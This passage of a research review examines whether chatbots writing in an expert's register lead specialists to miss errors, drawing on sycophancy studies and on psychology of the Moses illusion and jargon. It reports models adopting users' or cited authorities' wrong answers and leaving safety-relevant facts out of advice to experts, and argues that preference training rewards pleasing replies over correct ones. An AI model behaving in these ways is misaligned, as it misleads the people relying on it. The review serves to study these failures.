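- Gauged user expertise is how much the user seems to know, judging by the replies. If Copilot explains what a cell is, for example, the user is probably a beginner.

| Level | User | Copilot | User as gauged from the replies |
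|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63.9% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Intermediate | 16.7% | 1.7% | 37.2% |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 34.9% | 21.3% |
| Expert | 1.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |

Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of conversations, although only 7% of users reached those levels. This is more a high default than matching, since most people, specialist or not, would have received an answer at one of those levels.

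Copilot's side of the conversation sounded expert 42.4% of the time, but by the third label, it seemed to address an expert only 1.1% of the time. A reply can show a great deal of knowledge but explain it as if to a layperson, which wouldn't sound like one colleague writing to another. The 1.1% is close to the share of expert users, but these totals can't show whether those replies went to the experts.

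Palta and colleagues then compared the labels with users' satisfaction, which a language model also estimated from the conversation, on a scale from −100 to 100. Satisfaction fell when the user's level was above Copilot's, and was negative on average once the user was one level ahead. The correlation between the user's lead over Copilot and satisfaction was −0.29 on complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something, and −0.04 on simple tasks, such as recalling a fact. Even on complex tasks, the difference in level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in satisfaction. Users at each level also tended to write more when Copilot answered at a similar level, although all users, including novices, were more satisfied with high-level answers.

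The results for experts come from about 400 conversations. The "expert" label also partly measures register, because GPT-4-Turbo's instructions described an expert as someone who can "use specialized terms and references". A student who had picked up the jargon might therefore be labeled an expert. When three of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model at least 70% of the time, but they used only three levels because they found five too hard to tell apart. The researchers did not check whether Copilot's answers were correct.

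Oddly, the model rated 17.3% of Copilot's replies as novice but only 5.4% as beginner or intermediate. Some of the novice replies may have been refusals or failed attempts, which would show no expertise and annoy the user. If so, part of the link between low-level answers and dissatisfaction comes from Copilot failing to help rather than from answers that were too basic.

### Satisfaction as a training signal

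An experiment gives better evidence that people like answers fitted to their level. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, had 40 students ask a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, the students rated their own expertise and then scored two replies, an ordinary one and one written under instructions to adapt the detail, terminology and difficulty to the student's rating. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary replies and 4.36 for the adapted ones.

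Sixteen of the students later rated replies from a newer model, GPT-5.3. The gain from adapting the replies was largest for questions where the students considered themselves experts, from 3.52 to 4.28, but there were only 25 of these. The ratings measured satisfaction and don't measure whether the adapted replies were more or less accurate. The adapted replies also differed in detail and difficulty, so the change in terminology may not be what the students liked.

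If people prefer replies at their own level, preference training will make such replies more common, whether or not they are right. The reason is that a well-fitted reply pleases the user every time, while an error lowers the rating only if the user notices it. The change in the average rating is roughly:

gain from matching − (extra errors × share noticed × cost of a noticed error)

Suppose that matching adds 0.65 points to a rating, as in the students' first set of ratings, and that a noticed error subtracts 3. If the matched style makes an extra 10% of answers wrong and users notice half of these errors, the errors lower the average rating by 0.10 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 points. The matched style would still be rated 0.50 points higher, so training would favour it. If matching also made errors harder to notice, as the hypothesis predicts, the reduction would be even smaller.

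All of these numbers except the 0.65 are invented, and the calculation shows only an incentive. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, where a pleasing style does not increase the reward.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. This doesn't remove the incentive to please users, who can be satisfied with an answer that does them no good. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, addresses the problem more directly by stating that personalization should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline", the lowest rank in its hierarchy of rules. This rule covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, so a hospital that uses a medical tool built by another company on OpenAI's models can't rely on it. The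 rule also leaves open which facts a model may skip when the user seems to know them already.

### Facts left out of answers to experts

In April and May 2026, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues tested whether six models gave everyone the same advice on giving up smoking (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026). They asked each model four questions, and began each message with a sentence or two about the user. The twelve invented users were a novice, an informed person and an expert at each of four ages. At 40, for instance, the novice was an office manager and the expert was a pulmonologist, or lung doctor.

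The researchers asked every question five times for each user, then used a word-matching program to count how many of seven topics each reply mentioned: nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit lines and stopping "cold turkey".

Five of the six models mentioned fewer of these topics to experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.17 topics for novices and 2.74 for experts. The gap was about 1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.5 for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 mentioned slightly more topics to experts (4.92) than to novices (4.72). When the pulmonologist asked Claude Sonnet how to quit, one reply covered only two of the seven topics and discussed the shame healthcare workers feel about smoking.

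Brevity doesn't fully explain why replies to experts covered fewer topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies to experts were slightly longer than its replies to novices (1,151 words compared with 1,093) but still covered fewer topics.

Expertise may not be the cause, however, because the users also differed in occupation and smoking history. The office manager had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, while the pulmonologist had hidden the habit for years. Yousefi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a difference between scenarios rather than an effect of expertise. The experts also said in their introductions what they already knew. The retired pharmacist, for example, was "very familiar with NRT [nicotine replacement therapy] and cessation drugs" but had never managed to quit, so a list of those drugs would be a poor answer. A cleaner test would keep the job and smoking history the same and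 change only what the user claims to know about treatment.

The count is also a rough measure of quality. A reply gets a point for mentioning "cold turkey" whether it recommends stopping that way or advises against it, and the count doesn't measure whether any of the information is correct.

All six models were also less likely to refer experts than novices to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of replies to novices and 26% of replies to experts, and Claude Haiku did so in 61% and 9%. It makes sense not to tell a lung specialist to see a doctor, but the specialist then gets fewer reminders that the answer may need checking.

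An omission is probably harder to notice than a false statement, though I know of no experiment that shows this. A reader can compare a false statement with what they know, but to notice an omission they first have to work out what a complete answer would contain. An expert is better at this than a novice, but may not think to do it when everything on the page is correct. The expert may also assume that the model left out a standard drug because everyone in the profession knows about it.

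Leaving out the drug may do little harm if the expert already knows about it. The omission is more dangerous when the expert has a gap in their knowledge or hasn't applied what they know to the case. Yousefi and colleagues point out that a pulmonologist who smokes may know that the drug varenicline exists without ever having looked into taking it.

Omissions are also hard to measure with hit rates and false-alarm rates, because readers can't flag a statement that isn't there. To study them, researchers would have to show readers both complete and incomplete answers and ask which are which.

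Models can write for an expert without leaving out facts. Yousefi and colleagues repeated the test but told the models to give every user the same core facts while freely adapting tone and vocabulary. Excluding the question about pregnancy, for which the medical advice is different, Claude Sonnet's average across all users rose from 3.71 topics to 5.08. Its reply to the pulmonologist now covered five topics, in clinical shorthand. The instruction narrowed the gap between novices and experts in three of the five models that had one. But Grok's average fell from 6.14 to 5.53, partly because it mentioned health risks less often.

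*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a model told to write in an "expert" style included more material in its answers. It added alternative set-ups and plans for system failures to technical answers, and extra options and breakdowns of risk to advice. Each addition could be reasonable, but together they made the answers less efficient. An experimenter who asks a chatbot for an "expert version" of a text will therefore probably get one that differs in content as well as in register.

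### Agreement with a specialist's mistakes

A user's question can also introduce errors into the answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, each with an incorrect opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Picking one of the four options at random would have matched the user's answer 25% of the time.

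The researchers then had the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced practitioner in a field. This changed each model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. They also found that one model's internal representations of the three levels, those of Llama 3.1 8B, largely overlapped. The claim of expertise seems to have made little difference to how that model processed the question.

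Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found much the same with 14 open models and about 42,600 factual questions. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between users who called themselves experts in the field, experts in another field or non-experts. On average, a wrong opinion made the models abandon 19.5% of their correct answers. This figure is not comparable with the 63.7%, which also includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

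Other wordings had much larger effects. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may turn the task into continuing a scenario where the model already holds the opinion. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 0.16.

That last result fits other evidence that models defer to experts who are not the user. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered medical exam questions after seeing a wrong answer that someone had endorsed. Its loss of accuracy grew with the endorser's rank, from 0.019 for a medical student to 0.356 for a board-certified physician. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models, including GPT-5.4, were generally more likely to switch to a wrong answer when the prompt attributed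 it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists.

Guo and colleagues call this the user's perceived expertise, but the physician and the economists are third parties. A message that a physician "just reviewed this question" also suggests that someone has checked the answer, which "I am an expert" does not. The results would apply to a junior doctor who tells the model what a consultant thinks, but they apply less to a consultant who gives their own opinion.

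Studies disagree, though, on whether the user's own authority makes models more sycophantic. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites four in which a user's certainty or apparent authority could do so. Seo and colleagues suggest that the type of question explains some of the disagreement, because earlier studies often included questions open to dispute, where deferring to an expert is more reasonable. Specialists ask many such questions.

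The difficulty of a question may affect whether a model agrees with a user's mistake more than the user's credentials do. Guo and colleagues asked each model the same question many times and treated it as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a wrong alternative. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when it was certain and 21.9% when it was not. On medical diagnosis the difference was much smaller, 16.6% compared with 18.1%. If specialists ask harder questions than other users, models will be uncertain more often and may adopt more of the specialists' mistakes, even if the specialists' qualifications have no effect.

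Other information about the user can affect agreement. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users, including their age, education and personality, and had another model compare the personalized replies with unpersonalized ones. In debates, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons. When users asked for personal advice, it was more accepting of their view of the problem in only 26.8%. Personalization had no systematic effect on sycophancy in factual questions.

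Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, which was that of a peer in the debates and an adviser in the other conversations. A model that writes to a doctor as a colleague might act more like a peer and defer to the doctor more easily. This is speculative, because the descriptions didn't include expertise in a field and the study didn't vary register.

### Leading descriptions of a case

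A user can steer a model by stressing the details that fit a favoured explanation, even without claiming any authority. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 1,273 cases from a set of US medical licensing questions. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient. Six models, each either the same as the patient model or a different one, played the doctor for three rounds before choosing one of four answers. In one version the patient described the case neutrally, and in the other the patient believed in a wrong answer and emphasised whatever supported it.

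The biased descriptions lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing, and GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. All six models are old, and the stronger ones lost less, so the effect may be smaller in current models.

Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. This is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy, because with three wrong options a third of random errors would match anyway, and the researchers chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief.

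The biased patients may have left out information that the models needed, although the researchers instructed them to keep the contradictory details and only play them down. In a further test, a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, made the diagnosis from the finished conversation. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models, which suggests that the conversations still contained much of the necessary information. Some of the gain may instead reflect o1-mini's greater ability.

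Doctors can do something similar when they summarise a case with a diagnosis already in mind. If that diagnosis is wrong and the model returns it in professional language, the error matches both the doctor's expectations and their register. If the doctor misses it, an experimenter can't attribute the miss to register without also testing an error the doctor did not expect.

### Claiming expertise and writing like an expert

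In most of these experiments, the model was told about the user's expertise in a sentence. Specialists often show it instead, through the terms they use and the things they don't explain. A doctor might write "I'm a doctor. Is spironolactone safe for someone with high potassium?", which states expertise in plain language, or "Spironolactone with a K of 5.8?", which few people outside medicine would write. A model could ignore the stated profession but respond to the specialist wording, so the small effects of claimed expertise don't show that writing like an expert has a small effect too.

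Models can partly infer a writer's expertise from their writing. In one test by Park and colleagues, GPT-4.1 estimated students' self-rated expertise from the text of their questions, with an average error of 0.49 on a five-point scale. Rating every question as a novice's would have given an average error of about 0.95. But the model also saw ten earlier questions from the same student, along with the student's ratings, so its estimates weren't based on the new question alone.

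A user's wording can also mislead a model about their expertise. One student, a self-described expert, asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two methods of scheduling computer tasks. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 judged the student to be a novice because the request was so broad. It judged correctly when it also had data on how fluently the student had typed the technical terms.

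*This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) comes closer to testing how an expert's writing affects the answer. It put questions about treatments for 14 medical conditions to several models, in technical and in plain language, and varied the framing separately. In both styles, changing the framing generally made the answers agree less often about the evidence. A doctor therefore can't count on technical language to protect against the effect of a leading question.

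Researchers could separate the two cues fully by sending each question in four versions, in technical and in plain language, each with and without a claim of expertise. They would also need to keep the user's confidence and choice of pronoun the same, because both had large effects in the experiments by Seo and colleagues and may vary with profession. For example, a doctor might write "we started her on spironolactone" on behalf of a team. If such habits make models more agreeable, specialists could receive more errors because of how they write, even when stating their qualifications makes no difference.

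## The Moses illusion: why specialists miss errors they could correct

People often miss errors that they know enough to correct. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is relevant to the last step of the hypothesis, that reduced scrutiny can outweigh an expert's knowledge, because these people have the knowledge but don't use it.

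### How a wrong word gets past the reader

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, and they excluded answers from people who didn't know the relevant fact. Participants still gave the illusory answer 52.3% of the time across four questions, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's 2020 review, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. When Erickson and Mattson instead asked whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. This task is closer to checking a chatbot's answer, but it also put the wrong name at the start of the sentence, where readers are more likely to notice it. The illusion disappeared when the wrong name was "Nixon".

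According to Song and Schwarz (2008) in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, the best-supported explanation is that readers check a sentence in up to two passes. They first compare it roughly with what they remember. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water, so the sentence fits well enough and the reader moves on. The second pass is a careful inspection that would find the wrong name, but readers make it only when the fit is poor, as with Nixon on the Ark.

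People seem to miss the mistake, which counts against the simpler explanation that they notice it and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some participants to take questions literally and others to ignore small mistakes. Ignoring mistakes was the easier task, but it should have been the harder one if people normally noticed a mistake and then overlooked it. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered "can't say" as an option for every question. Their 98 students answered 40 questions, half of them distorted, and still gave the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted ones.

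The students chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones. If we treat "can't say" as an objection, these averages give a d′ of about 0.98 and a c of about 0.76, which means the students had some ability to tell the two kinds of question apart but were strongly inclined to accept both. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid participants for correct answers, which reduced the illusion only slightly, so laziness is not the main cause. Ignorance is not the main cause either, because the illusion rate in their second experiment fell only from 54% to 52% when they excluded questions whose underlying fact the participant didn't know.

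Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, have since revised the two-pass account. Their participants first answered under time pressure while also doing a memory task, then answered again without a time limit. Some caught the error in their first answer, so a slow second pass isn't always necessary. Those who missed it were less confident than when they answered questions without errors, even in their rushed first answers. Readers who miss an error may therefore still have a slight sense that something is wrong. If professional wording reduces scrutiny, it could do so by making that doubt easier to dismiss, though nobody has tested this.

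### Technical terms from the right field

A wrong word's closeness in meaning to the right one affects how often readers miss it and how much they doubt their answer. Beucler and colleagues list close and more distant substitutes. For Cinderella, the close substitute is Snow White and the distant one is Pocahontas. For North Korea, the close one is South Korea and the distant one is "East Korea".

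Professional vocabularies contain many pairs of terms as close as Cinderella and Snow White. For example, hypokalaemia (too little potassium in the blood) and hyperkalaemia (too much) appear in the same kinds of medical notes. Spironolactone can be a reasonable treatment for hypokalaemia, so "start spironolactone to correct the hyperkalaemia" differs from a sensible sentence by one prefix. The two words also sound alike, with the same number of syllables and the same first vowel. Research that Speckmann and Unkelbach review found a stronger illusion when words shared features like these.

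Plain language has close pairs too. One of Beucler and colleagues' questions is about the year Germany won the Second World War, with "win" substituted for "lose". A reader could similarly miss "high potassium" written in place of "low potassium". The explanation therefore predicts that technical errors are harder to see when the technical terms are closer to each other, in meaning or sound, than the plain ones, not merely because the errors are technical.

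How similar two terms seem also depends on the reader. Hyperkalaemia and hypokalaemia may look nearly identical to a layperson, but a kidney specialist knows that they have different causes and call for opposite treatments, and so may notice the wrong one even in a rough comparison. The rival hypothesis could be right for this reason, because precise terms would seem less alike to an expert than to anyone else.

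### Specialists in biology and history

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether the illusion disappears when the error is in the reader's own field. They had graduate students in biology and history answer questions from both fields while watching for errors. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" The forty-niners went to California for gold. A group that was simply more careful would have done better in both fields, not just its own.

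The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. But they still missed some, even when Cantor and Marsh put the wrong words in bold and underlined them. The students probably read those words but failed to compare them with what they knew.

A psychologist writing in The Conversation gives an example from biology: "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?" Biology graduate students were less likely than history students to try to answer it, but some still did. Helium is a good substitute for hydrogen because they are the two lightest elements, both are gases, and their names begin with the same letter.

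This is good evidence that specialists don't always use basic knowledge of their own field. It is weaker evidence of how often a practising doctor would miss an error in medical advice. Graduate students have less experience than practising doctors, and a trivia question draws attention to the missing answer and away from the assumption containing the mistake. Cantor and Marsh also compared fields and readers, not registers, so the experiment doesn't show whether more professional wording would have led the biologists to miss more errors or fewer.

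People also miss errors in statements, even when their task is to find them. The article in The Conversation describes experiments with stories that mixed facts with false claims, such as that Saturn is the largest planet. Readers who judged the stories sentence by sentence caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%. They therefore missed more than half of the errors they could have caught.

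Slowing down an audio version of the stories gave listeners more time, but they repeated more of the false facts in a later quiz. Printing the key information in red had the same effect. Readers picked up fewer false facts when they were asked to edit the story and mark inaccurate statements. This suggests that a specialist checking a chatbot's answer would benefit more from looking for errors than from reading slowly.

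### Repeated falsehoods and what readers already know

In the illusory truth effect, people are more likely to believe a statement that they have seen before. Repetition makes the statement easier to process, and readers take the ease as a sign of truth. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that this can happen even when people know the answer, contrary to what psychologists had long assumed. For instance, repetition made people more willing to accept that a sari is the short pleated skirt Scots wear, even if they knew that the skirt is called a kilt.

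The crux is whether ease or knowledge comes first. Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how a reader judges a statement. In both, K is the chance that the reader retrieves the relevant fact, F is the chance that ease leads the reader to accept the statement, and G is the chance that a guess comes out as "true". The chance of accepting a false statement is then:

ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

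knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose an expert retrieves the relevant fact 90% of the time and, when guessing, answers "true" half the time. Suppose also that matched register raises F, the chance of accepting a statement because it reads easily, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the expert relies on ease before knowledge, the share of false statements accepted rises from 14.5% to 24%. If the expert relies on knowledge first, it rises only from 5.5% to 6%. The same increase in F therefore has 19 times as large an effect when ease comes first. For a novice who retrieves nothing, the two models give the same result.

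Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. It reanalysed seven existing data sets and revised both models, partly because people may find it harder to retrieve a fact that contradicts a statement than one that supports it. Neither revised model fitted clearly better than the other.

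The same paper reports two new experiments. In the first, with 198 people, repetition had the largest effect on true statements (0.37 standard deviations), a smaller effect on plausible falsehoods (0.25) and the smallest on glaring ones (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model did not. In the second, 126 students saw either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though not well. The evidence now favours the knowledge-first model, which is reassuring for experts, but repetition had a small effect even on glaring falsehoods.

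Knowledge-first judgment protects an expert only if the relevant fact comes to mind. K is the chance of retrieving that fact while reading, which can be much lower than the chance of knowing it, as the missed errors in the stories show. Matched register could therefore raise F by making the text easier to read, or change K by making the fact more or less likely to come to mind.

### Easy and hard fonts

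Song and Schwarz tried to change how easy a question was to read without changing its words. They gave undergraduates two questions in either easy-to-read black Arial or grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. The first question had no error and asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second named the wrong person. For 32 students it was the Moses question, and for another 60 it asked what swallowed Joshua, when the man in the story is Jonah. The researchers told everyone to write "can't say" if a question had no correct answer as worded.

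| Distorted question and font | Illusory answer | "Can't say" | Correct answer to the sound question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses, easy font | 88% | 6% | 88% |
| Moses, hard font | 53% | 40% | 53% |
| Joshua, easy font | 47% | 23% | 63% |
| Joshua, hard font | 23% | 40% | 50% |

The hard-to-read font reduced the illusion in both experiments, but students who read it were also less likely to name Switzerland. That drop was not statistically reliable in the second experiment alone, but it was when Song and Schwarz combined the two. They argue that a hard-to-read font makes people distrust the first answer that comes to mind, so they avoid some wrong answers but also reject some right ones.

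In the Moses experiment, the share of students who gave the obvious answer fell from 88% to 53% on both questions. This looks more like general caution than better error detection. However, nobody in either font condition answered "can't say" to the question that contained no error. Without such false alarms, we can't separate greater suspicion from a better ability to tell flawed questions from valid ones.

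The Moses result also comes from only 32 students. Fifteen of the 17 who read the question in an easy-to-read font gave the illusory answer, compared with 8 of the 15 who read it in a hard-to-read one. Song and Schwarz report a p-value below 0.02, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about 0.05 for the same counts.

Larger experiments found that hard-to-read fonts didn't help people solve problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In an early experiment, 20 Princeton students solved an average of 2.45 problems in a hard-to-read font, while 20 others solved 1.90 in a normal one. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015)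 pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 people, the averages were 1.42 in hard-to-read fonts and 1.43 in normal ones, and only the original experiment had found a significant benefit.

In the experiments that recorded time, people took slightly longer with the hard fonts, about 53 seconds compared with 50, but their answers were no better. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2021) found no benefit for verbal problems either, in an experiment with 310 people. In a second experiment with 311 people, telling participants to pay attention and reflect substantially raised the share of verbal problems they solved, so people could have thought harder than the hard fonts prompted them to.

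The Moses question differs from reasoning problems because a reader only has to remember Noah to see the mistake. Meyer and colleagues also report the only large replication of the Moses version, in which Meyer and Frederick gave the question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston in 2012. In the normal font 69% answered "two", and in the hard font 66% did. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for the difference is about eight percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with a drop of up to 11 points but not with the 35-point drop that Song and Schwarz found.

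However, Meyer and Frederick did not warn people that a question might be faulty, and a hard font may help only readers who are already looking for mistakes. A student replication, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), kept the warning. In it, 92% of people (23 of 25) gave the illusory answer in the easy font, compared with 69% (18 of 26) in the hard one. Allen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.08. This is weak evidence, and a large replication with the warning would be more informative. The effect of fonts on missed errors is probably much smaller than Song and Schwarz's figures suggest, and it may be zero.

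### From fonts to register

Unlike a faint, ornate font, which is harder for everyone to read, a register can be easy for one reader and hard for another. "Hyperkalaemia secondary to spironolactone" may be easier for a cardiologist than "too much potassium in the blood because of the water tablet", which is longer and not how cardiologists write to each other. For a patient, the plain version is clearly easier. If ease reduces scrutiny, technical wording should make the cardiologist less careful and the patient more careful. An experiment that averaged over both kinds of reader could find no effect because these opposite effects cancelled out.

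No published experiment seems to have given the same specialists technical and plain versions of a text, measured how easily they read each one, and counted the errors they missed. Matched register plausibly makes reading easier for experts, but whether it does, and by how much, has not been measured.

The font experiments used large differences in ease of reading. In the biggest experiment that Meyer and colleagues pooled, participants rated the hard font 3.7 on a five-point scale of difficulty and the normal font 1.8. A cardiologist can read both plain and technical English comfortably, so the difference between those is probably smaller. If a large difference in ease has little or no effect on performance, a smaller one is unlikely to make specialists miss many more errors. This weakens the version of the hypothesis that relies on easy reading. The font experiments are weak evidence on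 whether experts trust text more when it sounds like a colleague, because changing the font doesn't change how the text sounds.

Register may also affect which facts come to mind, which a font is much less likely to do. In the second experiment in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, participants were much better at telling true statements from false ones after a helpful hint than after an irrelevant one. For example, the helpful hint that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't came before a statement about which of the two has no engine. A precise drug name might similarly remind a doctor of what the drug does. But the experiment supports the rival hypothesis only indirectly, because the hint about fuel nearly gives the answer away and a drug name doesn't.

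### When errors become rare

Readers are better at catching errors when errors are common. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied how many questions were distorted. Participants missed many errors, but they were better at catching them when there were more. This is likely because finding one error alerts readers that there may be others.

If the same holds for AI answers, specialists will catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model makes fewer of them, but they may still miss fewer errors in total. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 statements and a specialist catches 70% of the errors, leaving six. If a better model makes only two errors in 100 statements and the specialist catches half, one remains.

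The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. As models improve, obvious mistakes, like Nixon on the Ark, may disappear first, so a larger share of the errors left would resemble the right answer. Specialists would then miss a larger share of errors for two reasons unrelated to register. Researchers comparing an older model with a newer one that matches register more closely could easily mistake these effects for an effect of wording.

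Experiments with many planted errors may therefore make readers look more vigilant than they are in ordinary use. Speckmann and Unkelbach distorted half of their questions, far more than a specialist would accept from a tool they use every day. Researchers studying register would need to keep the error rate the same in both wordings, and preferably low. But a low rate makes the experiment more expensive, because each reader sees only a few errors.

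Missed errors can also affect what people remember. Participants in the experiment by Bottoms and colleagues later repeated some of the errors they had missed when answering general knowledge questions, and prior knowledge did not prevent this. Researchers may therefore underestimate the illusion, because they often check afterwards whether participants knew the right answer and exclude those who didn't. Some of those people may have known it until they read the distorted question.

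## Technical-sounding nonsense: which readers it impresses

In the Moses experiments, specialists missed wrong words in simple questions. Other researchers have added superfluous technical language to a text and measured whether readers then think better of it. In most of these studies, the added language impressed only readers who didn't know the jargon. If it had impressed experts as much as laypeople, professional wording could make experts more willing to accept a mistake.

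### The Dr Fox lecture

For a study published in 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor, Michael Fox, lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. Significance, a statistics magazine, reports that Fox knew nothing about the subject and borrowed phrases from a *Scientific American* article. Farnam Street's *Rating teachers is educational seduction* quotes the researchers as saying they coached him to use "double talk, neologisms, non sequiturs, and contradictory statements".

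Fox gave the hour-long talk to three groups, 55 people in all, and took questions for half an hour each time. The listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. Armstrong (1980) reports in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* that none of them realised the talk was nonsense. More than 90% said it had stimulated their thinking, but Walker points out in a short commentary that nobody asked whether they had understood it.

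The Dr. Fox lecture is weak evidence that jargon fools experts. The listeners were professionals, but not in game theory, so most of them probably couldn't have checked the mathematics. Fox didn't also give a sensible lecture on the same subject for comparison, so we can't tell whether the nonsense lowered the ratings. He was also funny and confident, and the researchers did not test the words without the performance.

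The questionnaire made it easy to praise a talk that made no sense. According to someone in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* who had read the original paper, it asked, among other things, whether the speaker seemed interested in the subject and presented it in an interesting way. A listener who had understood nothing could honestly answer yes to both questions. One listener wrote "Too intellectual a presentation", which may have been a polite way of admitting that they had not understood the talk.

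In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original Dr. Fox film to university students, who also rated the lecture favourably, even without the introduction that presented Fox as a world authority. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture* that a class of graduate students who had studied game theory rated it favourably too. But when Peer and Babad asked the students whether they had learned anything, almost all said no. People can enjoy a meaningless talk and rate it highly without believing that it taught them something, so a good rating, even from people who know the subject, doesn't show that they missed the problem.

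### Why jargon appeals to laypeople

Written explanations remove the effect of the performer. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 laypeople. Some explanations were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. Complete explanations gave every step between cause and effect, and minimal ones fell in between.

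For example, some sweets give off light when crushed, and the circular explanation was that crushing them can produce light. Cruz and Lombrozo either added jargon to this explanation or replaced plain words with it. Both versions included the phrase "charged leptons collide" (electrons are one kind of charged lepton). The table shows how many points the jargon raised or lowered readers' average ratings. The changes of 0.10 or less could easily be due to chance.

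| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that laypeople notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume a technical term fills it. In a later experiment, readers reported smaller gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers didn't need to learn anything from the terms to find the explanations more satisfying. When readers had to write their own explanation, their satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, presumably because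 they discovered they couldn't explain the process.

Matched register might lower scrutiny by making text easier to read or by making its source seem more expert. Ease of reading can't explain why laypeople liked the jargon, because replacing plain words with jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but harder to understand. Apparent expertise doesn't explain it well either, because jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations but made only the circular ones more satisfying.

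A specialist who knows what leptons are can judge whether they explain the light. But specialists may still overlook a gap because they assume the missing step is common knowledge in the field, as they may with facts that models leave out of answers to experts. Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments can't test this, because they had no expert readers.

### Readers who know the jargon

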